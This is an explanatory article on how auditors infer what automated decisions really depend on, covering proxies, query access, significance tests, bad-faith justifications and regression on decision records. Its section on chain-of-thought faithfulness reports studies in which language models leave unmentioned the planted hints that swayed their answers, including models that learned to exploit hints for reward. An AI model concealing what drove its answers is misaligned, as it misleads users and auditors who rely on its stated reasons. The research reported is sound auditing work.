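# How auditors infer the real basis of automated decisions when reasons are missing or unreliable

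## What an auditor is trying to find, and what the auditor can see

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes on its own or largely determines, such as whether a bank lends, whether an employer reads an application any further, whether an agency pays a benefit, or whether a court releases a defendant before trial. There is no sharp line between automated and human decisions. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), New York City's Local Law 144, which has governed hiring software since 2023, covers any tool that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to substantially assist or replace discretionary judgment in hiring or promotion. *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions* (Rieke, Robinson and Bogen) describes automated decisions as a mix of human judgment, conventional software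 and statistical models. It treats a system's purpose and the policies around it as at least as important as its technical details, and often more important.

The people concerned often get no reason, or get one that they cannot check. Finding out what the decision in fact depended on then falls to an external auditor, meaning a regulator, researcher, journalist or claimant's expert who stands outside the organisation that runs the system. (Usage varies. Cen and Alur keep "external" for an auditor whom the organisation hires, and call a regulator or journalist a "third-party" auditor.)

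An auditor usually starts from a stated reason, which is any explanation that the system, its operator or an added explanation tool gives for a decision. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) reports that a Google search for her own name brought up an advertisement reading "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" from a company that sells public records. Google's explanation was that the advertiser had bid on that exact first and last name. This may well have been true, but it did not account for the word "arrested". A search for Jill Schneider brought up a neutral advertisement from the same company, although its database held an arrest record for a Jill Schneider and none for a Latanya Sweeney. A stated reason is faithful if it matches what in fact produced the decision. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar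 notion from the US standards agency NIST, under which an explanation is accurate if it "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output".

Many audits look for one kind of hidden reason, a protected attribute, which is a characteristic on which the law restricts decisions. For most US employers, the protected attributes under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 are race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. A system can depend on such an attribute without ever receiving it, by using a proxy, which is an input that carries information about another attribute and can stand in for it. First names are a fairly good proxy for race. In Sweeney's sample, they predicted race correctly for 88% of the black-identifying names and 96% of the white-identifying ones. Deleting the protected attribute from the inputs therefore does not ensure that decisions no longer depend on it. Upturn,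 the organisation behind the report by Rieke and colleagues, found in an experiment on a Facebook advertising tool that outputs could stay biased after demographic inputs were removed.

### Three senses of "basis"

The basis of a decision is what the decision actually depends on. This includes three things that are easily confused: the inputs that change the decision, the rule that combines them, and the aim the rule serves.

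In an invented example, a lender refuses a loan to a woman who earns 38,000 a year, has lived at her address for six years and missed one payment last year. The refusal letter cites the missed payment. The lender's software, which she cannot see, awards one point per thousand of income and two per year at the address. It subtracts 10 points for each recent missed payment and 15 if the address is in a listed postcode, and it approves applications that score at least 40. Her postcode is on the list, so she scores 38 + 12 − 10 − 15 = 25 points.

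Without the missed payment, she would score 35 and still be refused. Changing only her postcode would give her exactly 40, and she would get the loan. Another 15,000 of income would have the same effect. The missed payment cited in the letter did lower her score, and it can change the outcome for other applicants, but removing it alone would not have changed hers.

An auditor who had established all this would still not know the rule. Suppose the lender simply refused anyone in a listed postcode who earns less than 53,000 and accepted everyone else. This cruder rule would produce the same refusal and the same results for the three changes just tried. The two rules would differ only for other applicants. For example, someone outside the listed postcodes with a low income and three missed payments would be refused under the points rule but get a loan under the cruder one.

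An auditor who works out a rule may still not know its aim. The lender may have listed those postcodes because its earlier loans there went bad, or because it wanted to avoid the ethnic minority living there. Every applicant's points would be the same either way. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes a coach who consistently picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. Anyone could work out that rule by watching, but it has no aim behind it. It is arbitrary because it does nothing to help the team win the meet.

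The opposite case, innocent-looking criteria with a definite aim behind them, occurred in SABRE, one of the first large commercial computer networks. American Airlines owned SABRE, and travel agents used it to book flights on many airlines. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts that American's employees noticed agents tended to take whichever flight was listed first. The employees then chose ranking criteria, such as connecting points and nonstop service, that favored American's own flights. Competitors and agents could see that a long and expensive American flight often came out on top, and antitrust investigations followed. But the clearest evidence of the aim came from the company's president, Robert Crandall, who told Congress that American had built the system to give its own flights preferential display.

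### Rules that nobody wrote

People picked the criteria at SABRE, and they still do for some automated decisions. For example, an agency has a written policy on who qualifies for a benefit, and programmers translate it into code. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish this from software that imitates the past judgments of human decision-makers and software that derives its rule from patterns that predict some outcome. The latter two are learned systems.

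To produce a learned lending rule, engineers collect past borrowers' applications and records of whether each borrower repaid. They choose a type of formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and give these starting values. A training program then uses the formula to predict repayment for the past borrowers, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. The formula with its final parameters is the rule. The engineers choose the data, the outcome to predict and the type of formula, but the training program sets the final parameters, so the rule can count a certain postcode against an applicant without anyone having decided that it should.

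Reading the code of such a system is of limited help. Sandvig and colleagues point out that an auditor should not expect to find a line that checks an applicant's race and then discriminates. When a formula has many variables, it is nearly impossible to tell what the software will do without putting in actual values. Even simpler code can be hard to interpret. After Reddit published part of its ranking algorithm, expert programmers disagreed in public about what that part did. Knowing the training data is not enough either. Cen and Alur stress that the same data can lead to many different models, which may differ in accuracy and fairness depending on choices made elsewhere in the process.

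A landlord who turns a family away generally knows why, but a bank that uses a learned system may be unable to explain a refusal any better than a competent outsider could. The reason may then be missing because the bank doesn't know it, and any reason the bank does state is an inference that can be wrong even when given in good faith.

### Levels of access

How much of the basis an auditor can recover depends heavily on what the auditor can get at.

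At the lowest level of access, the auditor has decision records, which are past inputs and decisions that the auditor can read but did not choose. The auditor can use them to check whether groups fared differently and whether other recorded differences between applicants explain the gap. New York's law gives auditors this level of access by default. Cen and Alur report that its rules call for historical data and permit test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result. The rules also forbid auditors to infer a missing race or sex, so applicants whose race or sex the employer never collected are left out of the corresponding comparison.

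Records sometimes include later results, such as whether borrowers repaid or new employees performed well. The auditor can use these to examine whether the system held different groups to the same standard, but only for people it accepted, because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

An auditor with query access, which computer scientists call black-box access, can submit inputs of their choice and see the resulting decisions, but cannot see inside the system. The auditor can test which inputs change a decision by altering one and holding the others fixed, and with enough queries can approximately reconstruct the rule.

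Access to internals lets the auditor trace how the system processes an input to reach a decision, and study its components separately. Casper and colleagues call this access grey-box when it is partial, and white-box when it extends to all the parameters and intermediate calculations. They use "outside-the-box access" for access to documentation, training data and the findings of internal tests. Outside-the-box access matters most for finding out what a rule was meant to do. Around 2017, for instance, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes, which unintentionally amplified emotional content. Cen and Alur note that the public learned of the problem in 2021, from a whistleblower.

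Judging by their titles and abstracts, the two papers disagree about how much access an audit requires. Cen and Alur want query access as a minimum because its results are certainly about the system in use, whereas training data or a description of the design could fit many systems. Casper and colleagues call query access insufficient because there are too many possible inputs to try, so the auditor tests whatever seems relevant and can miss a rare failure. The papers disagree less than this suggests, since Cen and Alur concede that queries cannot show what developers intended. Queries are hard to improve on for establishing that a particular input changes a particular decision, but they are much weaker support for a claim that some input never matters, and an auditor needs other evidence to establish the developers' aim.

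### Chance and size

At any level of access, an audit commonly ends by comparing two rates. Suppose the records cover 100 applicants from each of two groups, and the system accepted 60 from one and 45 from the other. The software may well give the same answer every time to the same input, but chance partly determines who applies, and that alone can produce a gap.

The auditor begins with a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference. Sweeney's was that advertisements suggesting an arrest appear equally often regardless of the race a name suggests. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a gap at least as large as the one observed. For acceptance rates of 60% and 45%, it is about 0.034. If both groups had the same chance of acceptance, samples of this size would show a gap of 15 percentage points or more, in either direction, about one time in thirty.

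A result is conventionally called "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05, so an auditor who tests many systems with no real gap will raise a false alarm on about one in twenty. The p-value is not the probability that the system treats the groups alike, and a high p-value does not show that it does. With only 40 applicants per group and the same acceptance rates of 60% and 45% (24 and 18 people), the p-value rises to about 0.18 because there is less evidence.

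A confidence interval estimates the size of the gap as a range. In the example, the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 29 percentage points, so the disparity could be trivial or very large. With 1,000 applicants per group and the same rates, the interval narrows to 11 to 19 points. The 95% means that, over many repeated samples, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap.

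Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. They also point out that New York's rules require enough data for statistical significance but don't specify which statistical model the auditor should use, so the outcome can depend on the auditor's choice. Neither a p-value nor a confidence interval identifies a cause. If lending records show a gap between racial groups that is far too large to be due to chance, the cause may be race or a difference in income between the groups.

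### From landlords to algorithms

Social scientists were studying decisions with concealed reasons long before software made such decisions. Landlords and employers who discriminated had little reason to admit it. *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences* (Gaddis, 2017) presents the audit study as a field experiment for situations like this, where people don't answer surveys and interviews candidly. The method grew partly out of activism. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) begins with American civic groups of the 1940s and 1950s, which worked with researchers to document discrimination. These groups had no civil rights statutes to invoke, so they had to rely on persuasion.

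Riach and Rich's *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place* traces the controlled version to England, where in the late 1960s the sociologist Daniel sent matched actors of different ethnic backgrounds to apply for the same housing and jobs. This is a paired test, which compares how two applicants fare when they differ in one respect. Critics soon objected that testers might, even unconsciously, behave so as to prove discrimination. In 1969 Jowell and Prescott-Clarke instead used matched written applications, which removed the testers' behaviour from the test and which other researchers could inspect. These English tests predate the large US housing department studies of the 1970s, which influenced federal policy and which Sandvig and colleagues treat as the original audit studies. The best-known written test, by Bertrand and Mullainathan in the early 2000s, answered more than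 1,300 job advertisements with four résumés each. Résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

Researchers began applying audits to software in the 2010s; *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) dates the first papers to about ten years earlier. Sandvig and colleagues proposed a programme of such audits in 2014. Besides inspecting code, they suggested collecting what ordinary users see, querying a platform by script, creating false accounts, and paying people to act as testers. They also noted that the early housing audits estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually, while an audit of an algorithm usually accuses one large company, which can fight back. The meaning of "audit" has since broadened, and Vecchione and colleagues complain that it now covers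 almost any empirical study of an algorithm.

Sweeney's study, a year before that proposal, was already an audit in the older sense. She searched for 2,184 full names on two websites. On the site that carried more of the advertisements, a black-identifying name was 25% more likely to bring up one suggesting an arrest, a statistically significant difference. There were exceptions. Dustin, a predominantly white name, brought up arrest advertisements in 81% of searches on one site and in all searches on the other. The advertiser said it had given Google the same texts for groups of last names, regardless of first name. If so, some rule that the advertiser had not written made the advertisement depend on the first name. Sweeney left open whether Google's technology was reflecting a bias in society.

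## How much stated reasons are worth as evidence

A stated reason can be true and still be useless as evidence, as may have been the case with the explanations Sweeney received for the arrest advertisements. A reason is evidence of the basis for a decision only if a different basis would have led to a different reason. If a lender prints "insufficient income" on every refusal, the phrase will be correct for some applicants, but an auditor cannot use it to tell which ones.

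### No reason, or a standard one

An operator that gives no reason may be hiding something, protecting a trade secret or, if it uses a learned system, unable to explain its decisions. Silence is therefore weak evidence for any one of these explanations, and the auditor has only the decisions to work from.

Other operators write stock phrases in advance, and their software attaches one to each refusal, for instance the phrase for the factor that took the most points off the applicant's score. At the invented lender of the previous section, the woman lost more points for her listed postcode than for her missed payment. If the lender has no phrase for postcodes, the software uses the one for the missed payment. Her letter isn't false, but it leaves out her postcode, and a different postcode would have got her the loan.

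Stock phrases also tend to be vague, and the more rules a phrase fits, the less an auditor learns from it. "Credit history", for example, would fit a rule that counts missed payments, one that counts the years since the applicant's first loan, and one that penalises people who have never borrowed.

### Explanations from a separate tool

Some operators run a second program, such as the well-known tools LIME and SHAP, to explain the decisions of the first. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes both tools as fitting a simple model that predicts the complicated system's behaviour in a small region around one case. Roughly, the tool varies the application, records how the system responds, and looks for a weighted sum of the inputs that reproduces those responses. The inputs with the largest weights become the explanation. The simple model is called a surrogate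 model, since it approximates the system's rule from its inputs and decisions.

The explanation therefore describes the surrogate, and it is faithful to the system only where the surrogate matches it. Both tools assume a weighted sum, but many rules don't work that way. The cruder lending rule from before, for example, refuses anyone in a listed postcode who earns less than 53,000. The postcode determines the outcome for a person earning 50,000 but has no effect for a person earning 60,000, so no single weight for it is right for both.

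### Reasons from a party defending its decisions

The explainers discussed so far have been careless at worst. In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, Zhou and Joachims (2023) asked how well a decision-maker acting in bad faith could defend its decisions using only simple, true statements. They point out that legal texts on a "right to an explanation" do not say how to tell an explanation from a rationalisation.

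They used the records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the commercial software COMPAS had scored for risk of reoffending. They set aside 1,235 people as test cases and treated the rest as a public record that a defendant could use to check any claim. Each justification could cite at most two facts about a person, such as the current charge and the number of earlier convictions, but not race, sex or age. People in the record who shared those facts had to have reoffended significantly more or less often than the population as a whole.

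Zhou and Joachims then simulated defending four sets of decisions: COMPAS's own, decisions that ranked defendants by race, random decisions, and perfectly accurate ones based on who went on to reoffend.

| Decisions defended | Share with a usable justification | Average share of cases fitting the justification that got the same decision |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 91% | 67% |
| Ranked by race | 88% | 61% |
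| Perfectly accurate | 92% | 66% |
| Random | 83% | 49% |

A defendant who checked the claim against the public record would have found it correct, even when race had determined the decision. The check can't reveal the basis of the decision because it tests a claim about people in general, which can be true however the software decided. A decision-maker who knows several facts about each person, and can choose which to cite after deciding, will usually find one that supports the decision. For more than two thirds of the defendants, usable justifications existed for both a high-risk and a low-risk decision.

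Defendants would struggle to expose the scheme by pooling their letters. The last column of the table shows the percentage of people fitting a given justification who got the decision it was used to justify. Random decisions are easy to distinguish by this measure, but the race-based ones score 61%, close to the 66% for perfectly accurate decisions. Any reason short enough to read leaves out most of a case and will conflict with some decisions, so there is no obvious score below which an auditor could infer bad faith.

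An explanation built by the auditor did expose the race-based decisions. When Zhou and Joachims allowed race among the cited facts (now up to three), agreement for those decisions rose from 62% to 92%, while for COMPAS it rose only from 67% to 69%. This comparison requires decision records but no official reasons, so an auditor who can negotiate for only one of the two should ask for the records. The experiment was a simulation with one crude template for justifications, and a legal standard requiring more specific reasons might make fewer decisions defensible. But Zhou and Joachims expect that records with more facts per person would make even more decisions defensible.

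### Reasoning written by a language model

A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, predicting each piece from all the text so far. It can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The model then predicts its answer from text that includes this reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the answer, unlike a letter written after the decision. But the text also includes the original question, so anything in the question can influence the answer directly, even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

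Developers train some models, known as reasoning models, to write out their reasoning at length. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the training favours reasoning that helps the model reach good answers, but does not directly reward a complete account of what influenced those answers.

Researchers test whether a model's reasoning is faithful by planting an influence and checking whether the reasoning acknowledges it. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, they infer that the hint influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

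Turpin and colleagues established the method in 2023, before the current kind of reasoning model existed. They showed that cues such as an authority's suggested answer systematically shifted models' answers without appearing in the reasoning (Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). In a 2025 study published by Anthropic, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chen and colleagues also found that models that learned to exploit hints for reward during training acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

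Young's own study repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), using 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. Hints influenced 10,276 answers. The share of these in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size hardly predicted this share, but the kind of hint mattered a good deal. Models acknowledged an answer key obtained by unauthorised access in 79% of cases, the professor's opinion in 54%, and a claim that they had given the answer in an earlier conversation in 36%.

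These figures look much better than Anthropic's, but it is hard to say how much has improved. DeepSeek-R1 scores 75% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's, a difference Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The definition of acknowledgement alone can change the results substantially. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for keywords, counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. With this method, the overall rate rose from 70% to 83%, the rate for the professor's opinion rose from 54% to 97%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B moved from seventh place to first. Presumably many of Qwen's texts mention the professor and then claim to reach the same answer independently.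 Whether that counts as acknowledgement is partly a matter of definition, so a rate means little unless the criterion is reported with it.

The denominator may also be too large. Young counts every switch to the hinted answer as influenced by the hint, but any change of wording can change a model's answer to a close question. Some of the responses that don't acknowledge the hint may therefore not have been influenced by it.

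Many systems show users the final answer and keep the reasoning in a separate text. By a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of an influence on the answer in about 88% of the reasoning texts and 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An applicant who receives only the answer may therefore see no sign of an influence that is plain in the operator's files, so an auditor has good reason to request the reasoning.

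### Asking the model directly

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in December 2025 and found that they mentioned a hint unprompted in 20.7% of trials. This rate is not comparable with Young's because it includes trials in which the hint had no effect, so there was no influence to disclose. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

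When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes in 99.4% of trials. Mehta takes this as a sign that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them, but the question was leading. In a separate condition, Mehta instructed models to report any hints before answering, and they appeared to report one in 68% of control trials that contained none. The true rate of false reports may be lower, because the software counted reports by searching for words such as "hint" and might have included denials that there was one. Even so, a model's agreement that it considered an applicant's postcode is poor evidence that it did.

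### Is an omission a falsehood?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the conclusion usually drawn from hint experiments. They argue that reasoning may leave out a hint and still correctly describe some of what led to the answer, because a model's computation involves many interacting quantities and any readable account has to omit most of them.

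They tested this on three small models. By the hint criterion, at least 80% of the influenced answers came with unfaithful reasoning. Replacing that reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. In those cases the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

They also had each model write its reasoning repeatedly. With the professor hint, Google's gemma-3-4b-it mentioned the hint at least once in 16 attempts for close to 90% of the questions. This standard is lenient, because even a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each attempt would produce at least one mention about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and an applicant normally gets only one letter explaining a decision. For hints hidden in formatting or in tags attached to the question, extra attempts hardly increased mentions,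 so the incompleteness of individual attempts does not explain those omissions.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing factor does not make the stated ones false, but the omission is what matters to an auditor looking for a forbidden factor. Their result still suggests that an auditor who can rerun the model should collect many accounts of the same decision and treat every factor mentioned as a lead. The auditor needs to search separately for factors that never appear.

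An auditor with access to a model's internals can sometimes do without the model's written reasoning. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers on models' internal calculations to predict whether a model would use a hint. The classifiers did as well before the model had written any reasoning as a language model that read the whole text, and they did better when applied after the reasoning.

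Developers have had trouble measuring the faithfulness of stated reasoning themselves. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published with the model, acknowledged that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Mayne and colleagues, who quote it, argue that hint tests become less useful as models improve, because a response that ignores the hint can't be scored. The open-weight models Young tested still followed between 20% and 45% of the hints on average, so the test could still be used on them.

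### What a truthful reason can save

Stated reasons can still be useful evidence. If the explainer is truthful, even one reason can replace hundreds of queries. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) prove this for linear classifiers in *XAudit*. A linear classifier, such as the invented lender's points rule, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. To find out whether a particular input, such as the postcode, can ever change a decision, the auditor needs to determine whether its weight differs from zero.

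Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of applications that differ only in postcode until a pair gets different decisions. If 1% of such pairs get different decisions, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one.

If each refusal comes with a counterfactual explanation, which is the closest application that the system would have approved, one query shows which inputs a linear classifier uses. The boundary between approval and refusal is flat for such a classifier, so the shortest path to it is perpendicular, in a direction that depends only on the weights. The counterfactual therefore differs from the original application in exactly the inputs with non-zero weights.

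The refused woman scored 25 and needed 15 more points. The squares of the four weights in the points rule (1, 2, −10 and −15) add up to 330, so the shortest route to approval changes each input by 15/330 of its weight. Her income rises by 0.05 thousand, her years at the address rise by 0.09, her missed payments fall by 0.45 and her "listed postcode" value falls by 0.68. These changes are in the ratio 1 : 2 : −10 : −15, so the auditor can read the rule's relative weights from them.

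The proof assumes that inputs can take any value, even impossible ones such as 0.55 of a missed payment. A real letter would suggest a change that a person could make, which reveals much less. The proof also assumes that the auditor knows the rule is linear.

A decision tree reaches a decision through a series of questions about the inputs, so the natural explanation is the path of questions that led to the outcome. In the worst case, the auditor may need about as many queries as the tree has nodes. In experiments on a credit-default dataset, *XAudit* reports averages of 17 to 54 queries with such explanations, compared with 176 to 905 for random testing.

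All these savings depend on the operator being honest. If the operator takes every decision and explanation from a model other than the one it really uses, the auditor cannot tell from the answers. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can partly check them. For a counterfactual, the auditor can easily submit the suggested application and see whether the system approves it, but it is hard to establish that the system would approve no closer application. For some other kinds of explanation, Yadav and colleagues calculate that checking would take more queries than an audit without explanations. They recommend auditing without explanations when the operator is likely to lie.

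### Do reasons help predict decisions?

Mayne and colleagues propose a test of faithfulness that requires no hint. It measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the system will do with similar cases. They asked 18 language models questions such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and collected an answer and an explanation. Other language models then predicted the original model's answer for a real patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the proportion of prediction errors that the explanation removes, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% gives a score of 33%.

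Every model's explanations helped observers, with scores from 11% to 37% over 7,000 pairs of cases. Any plausible explanation might help a little, so Mayne and colleagues also tested explanations from other models that had given the same answer. These scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower, which suggests that a model's explanation of its own answer contains some, but not much, information that another model's explanation lacks.

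Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not intervening. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men. The average score was 6% on moral dilemmas like this one and 43% on diagnosing diabetes. So explanations were least informative on the questions where an auditor is most likely to suspect an improper basis. These models also had no evident incentive to mislead, but an operator facing a lawsuit might.

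In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's behavior. They tested older models, including GPT-4, and compared reasoning written before the answer with justifications written after it. When language models made the predictions, the two were about equally useful, with the later justifications very slightly ahead, so the fact that reasoning came before the answer is not by itself a reason to trust it more.

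### Testing a reason by its predictions

An auditor with query access can put any stated reason to the same kind of test. Take the refused woman's letter, which cites her missed payment. The auditor first has to decide what the letter claims. Most readers would understand that she would have got the loan without the missed payment, and that nothing else stood in the way. The auditor then writes down what this implies for some changed applications, submits them, and compares the results. (The auditor would not see the points.)

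| Change to her application | Decision the letter implies | Points | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the missed payment | Approve | 35 | Refuse |
| Change to an unlisted postcode | Refuse | 40 | Approve |
| Eight years at the address instead of six | Refuse | 29 | Refuse |

The letter is wrong about the missed payment and the postcode. It is right about the years at the address, but almost any other reason would have been right about that too, so this counts for little. The lender might reply that it meant only that missed payments count against applicants. That weaker claim holds, because adding a second missed payment to the approved application with the unlisted postcode lowers the score to 30, and the lender refuses.

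One letter could be an exception, so the auditor repeats the test on 100 refusals that cite a missed payment, removing the missed payment from one copy of each application and changing the postcode in another. Suppose 90 of the first copies and 5 of the second are approved. An observer who ignored the letters and guessed that every refusal would stand would be right in 105 of 200 cases, and one who believed the letters would be right in 185. On the measure used by Mayne and colleagues, the letters score 84%. At another lender, 30 of the first copies and 45 of the second might be approved. The first observer would then be right 125 times and the second only 85, for a score of −53%.

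The changed applications have to be internally consistent. If the form also contains a credit score that reflects the missed payment, removing the payment without adjusting the score will make the payment look less important than it is. If a language model makes the decisions, it may answer the same application differently on different days, so the auditor should submit the unchanged application several times before treating a failed prediction as evidence against the letter.

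## Comparing groups in records of past decisions

An auditor who cannot submit changed applications may still have records of past decisions. The simplest way to use them is to compare how often two groups got a favourable decision. Suppose a lender approved 720 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 480 of 1,000 from group B. The approval rates are 72% and 48%, a difference of 24 percentage points. The selection-rate ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by that of the most favoured group, is 48/72, or 0.67.

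US employment guidelines attach a threshold to this ratio. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, describe the guidance of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work. A selection process has an "adverse impact" on a group if the group's ratio is below four fifths and the difference is statistically significant. To check significance, they calculate

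z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the rate for both groups together. The lower half of the fraction is the typical size of a difference due to chance. A z of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. In the example z is about 11, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If the lender had approved 18 of 25 applicants from group A and 12 of 25 from group B, the ratio would be the same but z would be only 1.73, and the guideline would not count it.

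The ratio can mislead when rates are very high or very low. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 80% of another has a ratio of 0.82 and passes the threshold, although it refuses the second group ten times as often. An employer that accepts 3% of one group and 2% of another has a ratio of 0.67 and fails, although the rates differ by only one percentage point. An auditor should therefore report the rates themselves. The threshold helps identify cases to examine more closely, but its legal weight is a separate matter.

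### Holding other factors fixed

Suppose the lender's records also contain each applicant's income.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 640 of 800 approved (80%) | 160 of 200 approved (80%) |
| Low income | 80 of 200 approved (40%) | 320 of 800 approved (40%) |
| Everyone | 720 of 1,000 approved (72%) | 480 of 1,000 approved (48%) |

Among applicants with similar incomes, the two groups did equally well. The whole 24-point gap arises because 80% of group A and only 20% of group B have high incomes.

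Splitting the records like this works for one or two factors. With ten yes-or-no factors there would be 1,024 combinations, many of them with hardly any applicants. Auditors therefore usually use regression, which fits a formula to all the records at once. With only the group as an input, the formula for the table is

approval rate = 0.72 − 0.24 × (in group B)

and with income added as a control it becomes

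approval rate = 0.40 + 0.40 × (high income) + 0 × (in group B).

The number in front of "in group B" is the estimated gap between applicants in the two groups who are otherwise alike. For yes-or-no decisions, analysts often prefer logistic regression, which estimates how many times higher one group's odds of approval are than the other's. An approval rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1.

### Leaving out a factor, or putting in the wrong one

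If the records had no income column, the auditor would attribute the 24-point gap to group membership, an error statisticians call omitted-variable bias. Its size here is the effect of the missing factor multiplied by the difference in how common that factor is in the two groups: 0.40 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.24. An auditor can use the same multiplication to judge a lender's claim that an unrecorded factor explains a gap. A factor that is 30 points more common in group A would have to raise the chance of approval by 80 points to explain this whole gap, which few single factors could do. The bias can also hide unequal treatment. If group B's applicants were stronger in some unrecorded respect, equal approval rates would mean that they had been treated more harshly.

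If the rows of the table were labelled "outside a listed postcode" and "in a listed postcode" instead of high and low income, every number would stay the same, and the regression would again put the gap at zero. But if postcode has nothing to do with repayment, the lender has been refusing many people in group B for no good reason, and controlling for postcode hides this. This opposite error is called included-variable bias.

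The zero correctly shows that the lender doesn't treat two people from the same sort of postcode differently because of their group, but it doesn't show whether the gap is justified. The approvals alone can't distinguish the income table from the postcode table, so the auditor needs outside evidence that a factor bears on repayment, even when that factor is income. Adding every available column to the regression reduces the risk of omitting a relevant factor but increases the risk of controlling for one that has no bearing on repayment.

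### Controlling for risk alone

In *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues deal with this through risk-adjusted regression, which replaces the list of controls with a single one, each person's estimated risk. Their main example concerns human decisions made during 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers could frisk people they had stopped, patting down their outer clothing, if they believed the person had a weapon. The decision to frisk thus had a clear purpose, and the records show whether each frisk turned up a weapon.

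They first trained a model on the frisks from 2008 and 2009 to predict, from everything recorded beforehand, whether the officer would find a weapon. They then used the model to estimate the risk for every stop in 2010 and 2011, including stops without a frisk. Finally, they fitted a logistic regression of the decision to frisk on race and this risk estimate. The results below are the odds of being frisked relative to those for white pedestrians.

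| Held fixed | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Nearly everything recorded before the frisk | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Controlling for all the variables removed most of the disparity. One of those variables was "furtive movements", which officers noted more often for some races than others. It predicted weapons poorly. Controlling for risk alone made the disparity larger than it was with no controls, because the stopped white pedestrians were more likely to be armed. By the model's estimate, 2.7% of them carried a weapon, compared with 1.5% of the stopped Black pedestrians and 1.7% of the stopped Hispanic pedestrians.

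Jung and colleagues also simulated ten million stops in which race played no direct part in the decision to frisk. A regression with all the controls correctly found almost no racial difference. But the simulated officers reacted to things that had little to do with weapons, so at equal risk the Black and Hispanic pedestrians had 1.6 and 1.7 times the odds of being frisked. The risk-adjusted regression recovered these figures. The first regression therefore tests whether race itself changes the decision, while the risk-adjusted one tests whether the decision rule fits its intended aim.

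The method depends on knowing that aim. If officers could legitimately frisk low-risk people in some places to deter crime, controlling for risk alone would be wrong, so the last row of the table also controls for location. The disparity between two groups can also vary with risk, which a single number can hide. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than equally low-risk Black pedestrians, but the reverse was true at high risk. Which of these two groups was treated worse overall therefore depends on how the analyst weights the levels of risk.

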